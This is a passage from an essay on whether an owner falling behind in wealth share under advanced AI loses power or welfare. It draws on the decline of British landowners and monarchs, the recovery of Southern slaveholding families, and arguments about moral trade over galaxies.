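The philosopher Michael Walzer proposed a way to cut such links in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He thought that a lead in one kind of good, such as money, should not bring a lead in unrelated ones, such as public office. Societies prevent this partly through blocked exchanges, which are rules against trading one good for another. *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a blogger's summary of the chapter on money, lists things Walzer thought money should not buy, including human beings, votes, officials' decisions,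 criminal justice, and exemption from military service or jury duty. Manuel Knoll, in *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice*, interprets the aim as equal freedom from domination, which is close to the veto A wants over what others do to it.

A critic in The New York Review of Books pointed out that wealth influences politics mainly by buying television time, not votes. A ban on bribery does not prevent that. Someone must also enforce blocked exchanges, and B could use its money to campaign for their repeal.

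Pagano adds that in agrarian societies, birth fixed a person's power and status, which determined their access to wealth and education. In capitalist societies, people more often acquire wealth and education first, and gain power and status through them. He admits that the contrast is schematic, but it suggests that a falling share of wealth is more dangerous in a capitalist society, where rank depends on wealth. Britain was moving from the agrarian pattern to the capitalist one when its landowners fell behind.

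### When were British landowners richer but falling behind?

In the mid-nineteenth century, a few thousand families owned more than half of Britain's cultivated land, according to a history textbook from Macmillan. The historian Lawrence Stone writes in the London Review of Books that these families also controlled the countryside as lords lieutenant and magistrates and held a solid majority in the House of Commons.

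Industry overtook agriculture in output and employment in about 1820, but farm production kept growing until the 1870s, and rents rose in the decades before the slump. Piketty estimates that British farmland was worth around four years of national income in 1700 and well under one year by 1910, while the country's total wealth stayed at around seven years of income. Between about 1820 and the mid-1870s, landowners were in much the same position as A.

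Cheap American wheat and refrigerated food then pushed prices down. Some landowners lost as much as half of their farm income in the fifteen or twenty years after 1878, and historians long dated the aristocracy's decline from this slump. Bond and Morton (2022), in *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018*, checked this against probate records, which value what people left when they died. They found that the average wealth of hereditary peers did not fall during the slump, in real terms or relative to wealth more widely, and that serious decline began only with the Second World War. Another of their papers, *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, puts the start after the First World War.

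Rothery (2007), in *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870-1935*, found that lesser landowners in three counties also kept their overall wealth by moving money from land into safer investments. But both sets of figures leave out land held in family settlements, which included most of the great estates, so they probably miss much of the fall in land values.

| Period | Landed wealth | Share of national wealth | Political position |
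|---|---|---|---|
| About 1820 to the mid-1870s | Rising | Falling | Kept a majority in the Commons, but lost the grain tariff in 1846 |
| Late 1870s to 1914 | Farm incomes fell, but peers' personal wealth held up | Farmland's share fell, but peers' personal wealth kept pace | Lost the Commons majority and the Lords' veto |
| 1914 to the 1970s | Falling, especially after 1939 | Falling | Lost more of the Lords' power to delay laws in 1949 |
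| Since the 1980s | Peers' personal wealth back at Victorian levels | Still well below Victorian levels | Lost most of their seats in the Lords in 1999 |

Only the first and last periods test what happens to an owner with plenty of wealth but a small or shrinking share. The first is fairly encouraging for A, because landowners dominated Parliament for half a century after industry overtook them. They did lose one important fight in 1846, when Parliament voted to remove the high tariffs on foreign grain that had kept up the price of their crops. The Macmillan textbook treats this as a sign of their declining influence, although many of the members who voted for it were landowners themselves.

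Losing the tariff seemed bearable at the time because rents kept rising. When American wheat arrived thirty years later, British landowners had no protection, while Germany's landowners got a new tariff in 1879. A could make the same mistake by giving up a legal protection in a prosperous decade because it did not need it yet.

Peers' estates regained their Victorian value in real terms during the 1980s, but peers did not regain their power. This is weak evidence that absolute wealth doesn't matter for control, because by then Britain had universal suffrage and the law had reduced the House of Lords to a revising chamber. It does suggest that regaining wealth is not enough to regain political power once the rules have changed.

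Landowners' lead in status shrank too. The Victorian Web reports that after the late 1870s, old families accounted for less than a quarter of country-house building. Between 1895 and 1914, two thirds of the new houses in one survey belonged to people with fewer than 150 acres. A rich manufacturer could now own a country house without the large estate that had once been needed to support one.

### What took Parliament from the landowners?

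The landowners' worst political defeats came between 1880 and 1914, when peers' personal wealth was holding up. If the probate figures are roughly right, a falling share of personal wealth can't have been the main cause. The obvious alternative is the extension of the vote. The share of men who could vote rose from about 12% before the reform of 1832 to 17% after it, 33% after the reform of 1867 and about 55% after that of 1884. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to almost all men and to most women over 30.

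But the early reforms did not remove the aristocracy from power. According to The Peel Web, the ministers behind the 1832 reform wanted to satisfy the middle classes while preserving aristocratic power. Berman notes in *On the Reform Act of 1832* that the act did not significantly change the elected government.

The 1867 reform gave the vote to many unskilled workers in towns. Berlinski and Dewan (2011), in *The political consequences of franchise extension*, used the sudden jump in the number of voters to separate the reform's effect from other differences between constituencies. They found that the reform changed how strongly parties contested seats and whom they chose as candidates, but found no evidence that it increased support for the Liberals. Berlinski, Dewan and Van Coppenolle (2014), in *Franchise Extension and the British Aristocracy*, found that the reform had no causal effect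 on the aristocracy's political role. Comparing constituencies can miss changes that affected all of them at once, such as a party adopting a new programme to attract poorer voters.

Blocked exchanges may explain more of the landowners' decline. Until 1871, rich families could buy their sons commissions in much of the army. Before Parliament introduced the secret ballot in 1872, a landlord could find out how his tenants voted and evict those who defied him. In 1883 Parliament capped what candidates could spend. After these reforms, landowners still collected rent, but it was much harder for them to use their estates to gain a seat in Parliament or a command in the army. The timing fits their decline well, but the farming slump and the wider suffrage of 1884 came in the same years, so nobody can separate the effects cleanly.

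The landowners' falling share may also have helped to bring about the reforms. As industrial towns grew richer, their residents had more means to demand votes. Aidt and Franck, in *How to Get the Snowball Rolling and Extend the Franchise*, tested explanations of this kind on the parliamentary votes of 1831 and 1832. They found only mixed support for the theory that modernisation leads to democracy, and some effect from popular support for reform. The threat of revolution affected supporters and opponents of reform differently. The landowners may therefore have lost power because their relative decline helped others to change the rules, but the evidence for 1832 is not strong.

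The House of Lords still had a veto over legislation. In 1909 the Liberal government proposed a budget with new taxes on land and high incomes, and the Lords rejected it. Two general elections followed in 1910. Before the second, the king secretly agreed to create, if necessary, enough new peers to outvote the opponents of reform. After the agreement became public in 1911, the Lords gave in and passed the Parliament Act by 131 votes to 114. They could no longer block taxes, and they could delay most other bills for about two years but not veto them.

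Peers lost this veto without first losing their fortunes, and afterwards they had less protection against taxes on those fortunes. The top rate of death duty, a tax on what people left when they died, rose from 8% in 1894 to 20% by 1910. It reached 40% in 1920, 65% by 1941 and 80% after the Second World War. The cost of two world wars explains much of the increase, and Parliament might have raised the money in a similar way even if the Lords had kept their veto.

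Death duties also did less damage than their rates suggest. In their second paper, Bond and Morton conclude that avoidance accounts for much of the apparent effect of death duties on peers' wealth. They also find that the aristocracy's share fell along with that of other rich people. The richest 1% of Britons owned around 70% of all wealth at the start of the twentieth century and less than 20% in the 1980s. The industrialists who had overtaken the landowners lost share too.

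Where one kind of loss led to another in these cases, elites seem mostly to have lost political power first and then wealth. This makes it more urgent for A to be able to block hostile laws than to keep up with B's growth.

### Did kings lose power gradually or by force?

Kulveit used the British Crown as an example of keeping a formal position while losing the power that went with it. Another commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that kings lost their power through bloodshed and the threat of it. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed. James II defied it and was replaced by a successor who accepted tighter limits. The American colonies broke away by force, and the French executed Louis XVI. In this account, Parliament asked British kings for their remaining powers only after these events, and the kings wisely agreed.

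The order of events in that last step is doubtful. No British monarch has refused to approve an act of Parliament since 1708, more than eighty years before the French Revolution. The last to dismiss a government was William IV in 1834, and voters soon returned the ministers he had removed. Force settled who would win a direct confrontation, and later monarchs gradually stopped seeking one. Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right, but the gradual change might not have happened without the earlier violence.

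Money mattered because kings depended on other people for it. By 1640 Charles I could not pay for a war against the Scots from his own income, because the cost of an army had risen far beyond what royal estates could support. He had to summon a Parliament that wanted concessions in return. An owner that is rich by the standards of earlier generations can run into the same difficulty if the cost of defence grows faster than its wealth.

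The comments suggest two further explanations. One is that most of the best writers were commoners, and some kings and aristocrats came to believe their arguments for popular government. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire because few defenders of the aristocracy were as witty. The commenter doubts that this would happen again with AI, since a side with 1% of the resources might be able to produce material about as engaging as everyone else's.

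People with a very small share of wealth can still influence culture. Kulveit gives the modern example of anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, which influence what Elon Musk thinks although he is more than ten million times richer than the people who write them.

Another commenter argues that medieval kings were less powerful than they looked, because they ruled only as long as the great landowners allowed it. The landowners tolerated a king because his court could settle their disputes without much bloodshed. When kings tried to rule without the landowners' consent, they weakened the reason for having a king. On this view, A could keep some influence by being useful to several larger owners who don't trust one another.

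### How defeated slaveholders stayed on top

Some elites keep control after losing most of their formal power. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, distinguish between power that the law grants, such as the vote, and power that people get by other means, such as lobbying, bribery or private armies. When a country becomes more democratic, an elite loses some of its legal power and has more reason to invest in the other kind. That investment can offset the loss partly or even completely. The result may be a captured democracy, which holds elections but keeps economic rules that favour the elite.

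A contest function shows how an elite's extra spending can fully offset a rise in citizens' power. Suppose control of policy is worth 1,000 units to the elite, and its chance of winning follows the difference form with *k* = 0.04. The elite spends until one more unit would add only one unit to its expected gain, which happens when its power exceeds the citizens' by 91 units and its chance of control is 97%. If the citizens' power is 10, the elite spends 101. If democracy raises the citizens' power to 60, the elite spends 151 and still wins 97% of the time. Under the ratio form with *m* = 1, the same rise in citizens' power would increase the elite's spending from 90 to 185, but its chance of winning would fall from 90% to 76%.

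These calculations assume that the citizens do not respond by spending more. That is plausible when millions of people each leave the effort to others. A could not count on B to hold back in the same way, because B is a single owner with far more money.

Before the American Civil War of 1861–65, about half of Southern wealth consisted of enslaved people, whom 21% of white households owned. Emancipation wiped out that wealth without compensating the owners. Between 1860 and 1870, the wealth of white Southern households fell by 38% at the median and 75% at the 90th percentile.

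In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (2019), Ager, Boustan and Eriksson linked census records across three generations to find out what happened to slaveholding families. They followed about 200,000 household heads from 1860 to 1870, 350,000 sons to 1900 and 130,000 grandsons to 1940. They compared families that had been equally wealthy in 1860 but had surnames more or less common among slaveholders in their county.

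At the 95th percentile of wealth, households with slaveholding surnames had about 15% less wealth in 1870 than those with other surnames. But surnames identify slaveholders only roughly. Ager and colleagues estimate that having such a surname raised the probability that a household had owned slaves from about 40% to 80%. This implies that slaveholders ended up about 38% poorer than families who had been equally wealthy but had owned no slaves.

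Their sons had caught up by 1900. If sons' wealth had depended only on what their fathers could give them, they should still have been 5–8% behind, and the data rule out a gap that large for almost every group. In a separate comparison among known slaveholders, those who had owned 18 or more people were 20% poorer in 1870 than owners of one person who had been equally wealthy, and their sons had recovered too. By 1940, grandsons from likely slaveholding families were more likely than comparable men to have attended high school and to hold white-collar jobs. In the version published in 2021, Ager and colleagues write slightly more cautiously that the sons recovered "almost entirely" and that the grandsons converged.

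Ager and colleagues think social connections are the most likely explanation. Sons of slaveholders tended to marry into other slaveholding families, especially ones that had lost less, and relatives could help with money or a job in trade or manufacturing. In North Carolina, more than 60% of mill owners in the growing textile industry came from prominent planter or farming families. Business talent is less likely to explain the recovery, because sons recovered just as well in towns, where the families they were compared with had often been merchants and manufacturers. Skill at managing farm labour is also an unlikely explanation, because sons recovered in counties that grew little cotton.

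The 1900 census did not record wealth, so the study estimates it from each man's occupation and where he lived. This method misses differences in wealth between large and small farmers in the same county. Only about one person in five could be traced from one census to another.

Slaveholding families also regained their place only among their neighbours, while the South as a whole had a smaller share of the country's wealth. In 1870 white Southerners had at least 50% less wealth than Northerners who had been equally rich ten years earlier. About a quarter of that gap remained between their sons in 1900, and a tenth between their grandsons in 1940.

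Local standing was enough to keep former slaveholding families in state government. Bellani, Hager and Maurer (2020) traced the backgrounds of Texas legislators and found that in 1900 about half still came from these families (*Enslavers dominated Southern politics long after the Civil War ended*). Their paper *The Long Shadow of Slavery* shows that these legislators voted more conservatively than others in the same party. Counties that elected more of them had worse educational outcomes for Black residents in the early twentieth century.

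These families kept most of their land, because plans to redistribute it had failed by 1866, and they regained control over the rules. Southern states passed laws that restricted freed people's movement and gave landowners first claim on tenants' crops, while the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups terrorised Black workers. States later took the vote away from most Black men. British landowners were increasingly losing both their land and their control over the rules. The electorate grew, and Parliament made it harder to turn wealth into votes. The two elites fared differently mainly because British landowners could not exclude voters as the Southern elite did.

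This comparison is an imperfect test of A's problem because slaveholders lost wealth in absolute terms, while A only falls behind. But it shows that an elite can keep political control after losing much of its wealth. The opposite happened in Britain, where the elite lost political control while still holding much of its wealth.

### What changes when machines do the work?

All these elites needed other people. Landlords needed tenants to farm their land, kings needed soldiers, and planters needed the workers they had once enslaved. That gave people outside the elite some leverage. Even in the defeated South, freed people refused to return to supervised gangs, and planters had to let them farm separate plots as tenants.

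Faithful AI would free A from this dependence. A's machines would not vote against it, join a rebellion or demand a share of the crop, so A should be less likely than past elites to lose control of its own estate. But B's machines would be just as loyal. British ministers made concessions partly because they feared a revolt that soldiers might refuse to put down. If B could defend itself without human soldiers, it would have less reason to make concessions to A.

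The elites' rivals were also people with similar wants. British manufacturers bought country houses, accepted peerages and married into old families. The ninth Duke of Marlborough married an American heiress whose fortune helped restore his family's finances. Southern families recovered partly because others wanted to marry their sons. An aristocrat could therefore trade status for some of the newcomers' wealth. A might do the same if B is a person who enjoys titles and good company, but A has much less to offer a trust instructed to reinvest everything.

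A would also have less time than British landowners, who fell behind over more than a century and whose families had decades to move money out of farming. In the standard example, A's share falls from 50% to 10.2% in twenty-five years. Faithful AI could help A reorganise its investments quickly, but courts and legislatures may not adapt as fast, and a rule that protects small owners is of little use if it comes after B is strong enough to ignore it.

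Pagano's contrast also suggests that rank could determine wealth again if whoever holds public office commands the machines that enforce property rights. A's share would then matter less than A's standing with those officials, and even B could lose its fortune by offending them.

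## What is lost with share if an owner's wants are met?

Suppose the officials who enforce property rights treat A fairly, and B never attacks. In year 50 A is safe and has nearly 590 units a year to spend. A's share of all wealth has fallen to 1.3%, and whether that is still a loss depends on what A wants the money for.

### Wants that fill up and aims that keep growing

More money adds little to some wants once they are met, such as those for a comfortable home, good health and time with family. But even if A values its spending logarithmically, it gains a great deal over fifty years, because its spending doubles almost seven times. This gain is the same however large B's fortune becomes.

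Other aims can be advanced further with more resources. Someone who wants to fill galaxies with happy people, or to prevent as much suffering as possible, would get as much from a second galaxy as from the first. If owners divide a fixed number of galaxies in proportion to wealth, A could achieve 50% of what is possible if the division happens in year 0, but only 1.3% if it happens in year 50. By waiting until year 50, A would lose more than 97% of what it could have achieved.

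As long as total resources are growing, even an owner with such an aim gets more done each year. A can pay for 117 times as many hospitals in year 50 as in year 0. It is worse off only compared with what it could have done by saving, or when growth runs into a fixed supply.

Selfish wants can also require vast resources. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, points out that someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies for their own sake. A desire for a long life can therefore be fully met only if some length is enough.

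Most people have both kinds of want, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the balance to change as people get richer. Suppose A's satisfaction each year is ln(*c*) + *g*/100, where *c* is what it spends on itself and *g* is what it spends on a vast aim. A gains 1/*c* from spending another unit on itself and always gains 1/100 from spending it on the aim, so it spends its first 100 units on itself and the rest on the aim.

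A's yearly spending does not pass 100 units until year 32. By year 50 the aim takes 83% of the budget, but A's share of wealth has already fallen to about 6% before A spends anything on the aim. An owner could consume happily for three decades and then find that it has given up most of what it now wants.

Billionaires' giving today suggests that this change may be rare. Forethought puts their total wealth at around $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. If A's large aims stay this weak, it may never miss the share it lost.

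### Were the aristocrats any worse off?

One reply to *Gradual Disempowerment* compares humanity with the aristocrats who lost influence during the industrial revolution. Few people now regret that change, for two reasons. The economy was not zero-sum, so aristocrats could lose rank without living worse. An heir with a modest trust fund and modern medicine probably has a better life than an ancestor who helped govern the country and died of smallpox. The change also benefited millions of people who were not aristocrats, whose lives matter too.

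The point about living standards fits A well, but the point about everyone else fits less well because A loses its share to a single owner, B, which has spent nothing for fifty years. Unless B eventually spends its fortune on other people, no one else's life improves to make up for A's loss.

A related argument is that almost everyone already lives without this kind of control. A typical worker has no influence over the economy, casts a vote that almost never decides an election, and has no say in which technologies scientists develop. Most of them are still reasonably happy and find meaning in their families, friends and hobbies, so it might make little difference to them whether distant bankers or machines run the economy.

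This is persuasive if A is one person, but less so if A is half of humanity, because large groups have influence that their members lack individually. Millions of voters can remove a government even though one vote almost never decides the result. If the group's influence shrinks to almost nothing, its members lose something, even if few of them notice.

They might also lose the chance to rise in society. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an essay that imagines the future as a richer, more unequal and much more static Norway. Everyone lives well, but people without capital can compete only in local social and political games, and anyone important owes their position to something their family did before advanced AI. Someone who wants to found a great company or change how their country works would find this stifling, however comfortable they were.

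### How much of the future could A lose?

Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment "an enormous loss of human potential" even when people are comfortable, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it had chosen. In the standard example, where B chooses the ends, humanity keeps its potential, but A loses most of its influence over how people use that potential.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, tries to measure such losses. It gives human extinction a value of 0 and the best future we could realistically achieve a value of 1. A future is worth less than 0.5 if getting it for certain would be worse than a coin toss between extinction and the best future.

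They then describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily, at peace, and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Many people would put its value close to 1. But if value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

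The same reasoning leads to strange choices. If A's aim is met in proportion to its share of space, A should give up a certain 1.3% for a 3% chance of half, despite the 97% chance of getting nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that proportional views can seem fanatical, since on such views a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Anyone who finds that choice absurd has a reason to think that A's loss is smaller than the percentages imply. MacAskill and Moorhouse also agree that many futures that score badly on their scale would be wonderful to live in.

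A's loss also depends on how much B's aims differ from A's. If both want to fill space with the same kind of happy life, A loses nothing when B owns the galaxies instead. B may even be more generous than A, because people who want to help future generations have a reason to save. But patient people can have any goal, including a misguided one. Forethought doubts that good advice from AI would make people's values converge, since most people show little interest in finding out what they would want after long reflection.

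For some aims, even half of space would not be enough. If A wants no suffering anywhere, it has to care about what B does with every galaxy B owns. Forethought considers a view on which the benefit of more good things and the harm of more bad things both level off. On that view, devoting as little as one part in 10²² of all resources to something bad could keep the future from being mostly great. An owner that holds such a view needs a larger share far less than it needs rules that bind B.

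### Does it hurt to have less than somebody else?

A might have everything it needs and still mind that B has more. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), Ben Thompson asks whether it matters who owns the robots if they meet everyone's material desires. He suspects many people would mind anyway, because they judge their lives by comparison. As a child in small-town Wisconsin, he felt that flying at age ten gave him some status, because many of his friends had never flown. Now anyone with a phone can look at strangers on private jets.

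Research on income partly supports him. In *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), the economist Erzo Luttmer found that Americans with the same income were less happy if their neighbours earned more. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about the same drop in happiness as an equal fall in one's own income. In 2020 the economist Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians widened by 29% after newspapers made everyone's tax records easy to search online in 2001.

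However, *Dos Capital* cites a recent meta-study in *Nature* which concluded that economic inequality is not associated with poor well-being or mental health. These findings can all be true. Comparison may please the people who come out ahead about as much as it upsets those who come out behind, as A does, so average well-being need not be lower in an unequal place.

But since people compare themselves mainly with those around them, distance from the rich may help. Thompson thinks settling other galaxies would put the very rich out of sight. Astral Codex Ten suggests the rich might move to gated planets, so that an ordinary person in the year 10,000 never meets anyone with a different level of wealth. People could also live in virtual worlds where each was the richest person around.

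Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026) makes fun of well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear ending up in a "permanent underclass". It argues that in the unlikely event that a few oligarchs own everything, the worst these well-off people can expect is a moon of their own, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. It says that trying to get a moon 20% bigger than everyone else's would waste the most important years in history.

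People who live on gifts depend on the giver, and the giver's heirs have no obligation to continue, even though being generous would take only a tiny share of their wealth. A billionth of the reachable galaxies is still 20 galaxies.

According to *Dos Capital*, Dwarkesh Patel thinks it would be wrong for the heirs of a technology billionaire to own galaxies even if everyone else could have $10 million a year. He objects that nobody could justify the difference. This objection does not rest on envy, so hiding the galaxies from view would not answer it. Mowshowitz would happily accept such a gap and asks only that politics be stable enough for people to enjoy their $10 million in peace.

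### Can owners trade their way out?

If A and B want different things, each may be able to get most of what it wants. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges that leave both sides believing the world is better. In an example from Forethought, people with ordinary values turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, while people who want as much total happiness as possible get every other galaxy. Both groups come very close to the best future they can imagine, even if one group is much smaller than the other.

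The essay *Stratified Utopia* gives a numerical example. One side values everything near Earth at 100 points and everything far away at 1, and the other side does the reverse. If each starts with half of everything, each has 50.5 of a possible 101 points. If they trade so that the first side holds everything nearby and the second holds everything far away, each has 100.

An owner with a small share can still make such a deal. Suppose A owns 1.3% of everything and cares mainly about nearby resources. B values A's distant galaxies at 1.27 points and everything B owns nearby at only 0.99, so even a full swap would leave B better off. Under Nash's bargaining rule, A would end up with about 65% of the nearby resources. The table applies the same rule to other combinations of aims.

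| A mainly wants | B mainly wants | A's wants met without trade | A's wants met with trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby resources | Distant resources | 1.3% | 64% |
| Distant resources | Nearby resources | 1.3% | 64% |
| Distant resources | Distant resources, for another purpose | 1.3% | 1.3% |

An owner that has reinvested everything for fifty years probably has vast aims, which helps A only if A's own wants are modest. If both have vast aims, trade helps only when the same resources can serve both sets of aims. For example, an owner that values bliss and one that values wisdom might create beings with plenty of each, but two owners devoted to different gods cannot combine their aims this way.

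Even without such gains, a settlement avoids the destruction that fighting would cause. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argues that groups with different values, including those who want to reduce suffering, can often expect more from a compromise than from a winner-takes-all struggle.

*Stratified Utopia* puts the chance of its near-and-far division at only about 5%, the product of four rough guesses: 75% that resources go to whoever values them most, 50% that both kinds of values have comparable influence, 45% that they still want different resources when the time comes, and 30% that the division lasts. The second guess looks too high for an owner as small as A if force decides who gets what. But in a market with secure property, A only needs to own something that B wants.

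Competition for status could also undermine the deal, because if A's people want to outrank B, they may want distant galaxies after all. The essay argues that people show off wealth through expensive things rather than large ones, and nearby land would be far more expensive than distant stars. Both sides would also benefit from agreeing not to waste resources on a race that leaves their ranks unchanged.

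Threats are more worrying. Forethought warns that one side could extort concessions by threatening to create something the other finds terrible. A is much more exposed to this if it cares about suffering everywhere than if it cares only about its own home, because B could threaten to cause suffering in a galaxy A will never see.

A and B may also find it easier to agree in year 0 than in year 50. Before people are rich, they will settle for enough to meet their ordinary wants. Once those are met, only their vast aims are left, and those are much harder to satisfy.

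### Which kind of control survives?

The comparison with aristocrats supports the claim that A keeps control of its own life, because A can still run its household and pursue its own projects. The argument that most people have never steered the world supports the same claim, but it leaves A with no say in where the world goes. Both arguments assume, without showing, that A can veto what B does to it.

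*On Owning Galaxies* disputes that assumption, noting that the Aztecs were very rich, but the Spanish had more military power and took their gold. The essay is mainly about AI that ignores human property. Faithful AI would not do that, but B could ignore A's property too. In the comments, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that if AI obeys its developers' published rules and the law, existing property might carry over into the new economy, partly because nobody would have time to replace it. That would preserve A's veto as long as the law and those rules protected it.

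Trade also depends on the veto, since B has no reason to trade for galaxies it can take. Where trade works, A gives up its say over most of space in return for a larger say close to home. An owner with modest wants loses nothing it cares about by this. But for an owner with vast aims that conflict with B's, the main use of its share was to influence what happens far away, and comfort and safety don't replace that influence.
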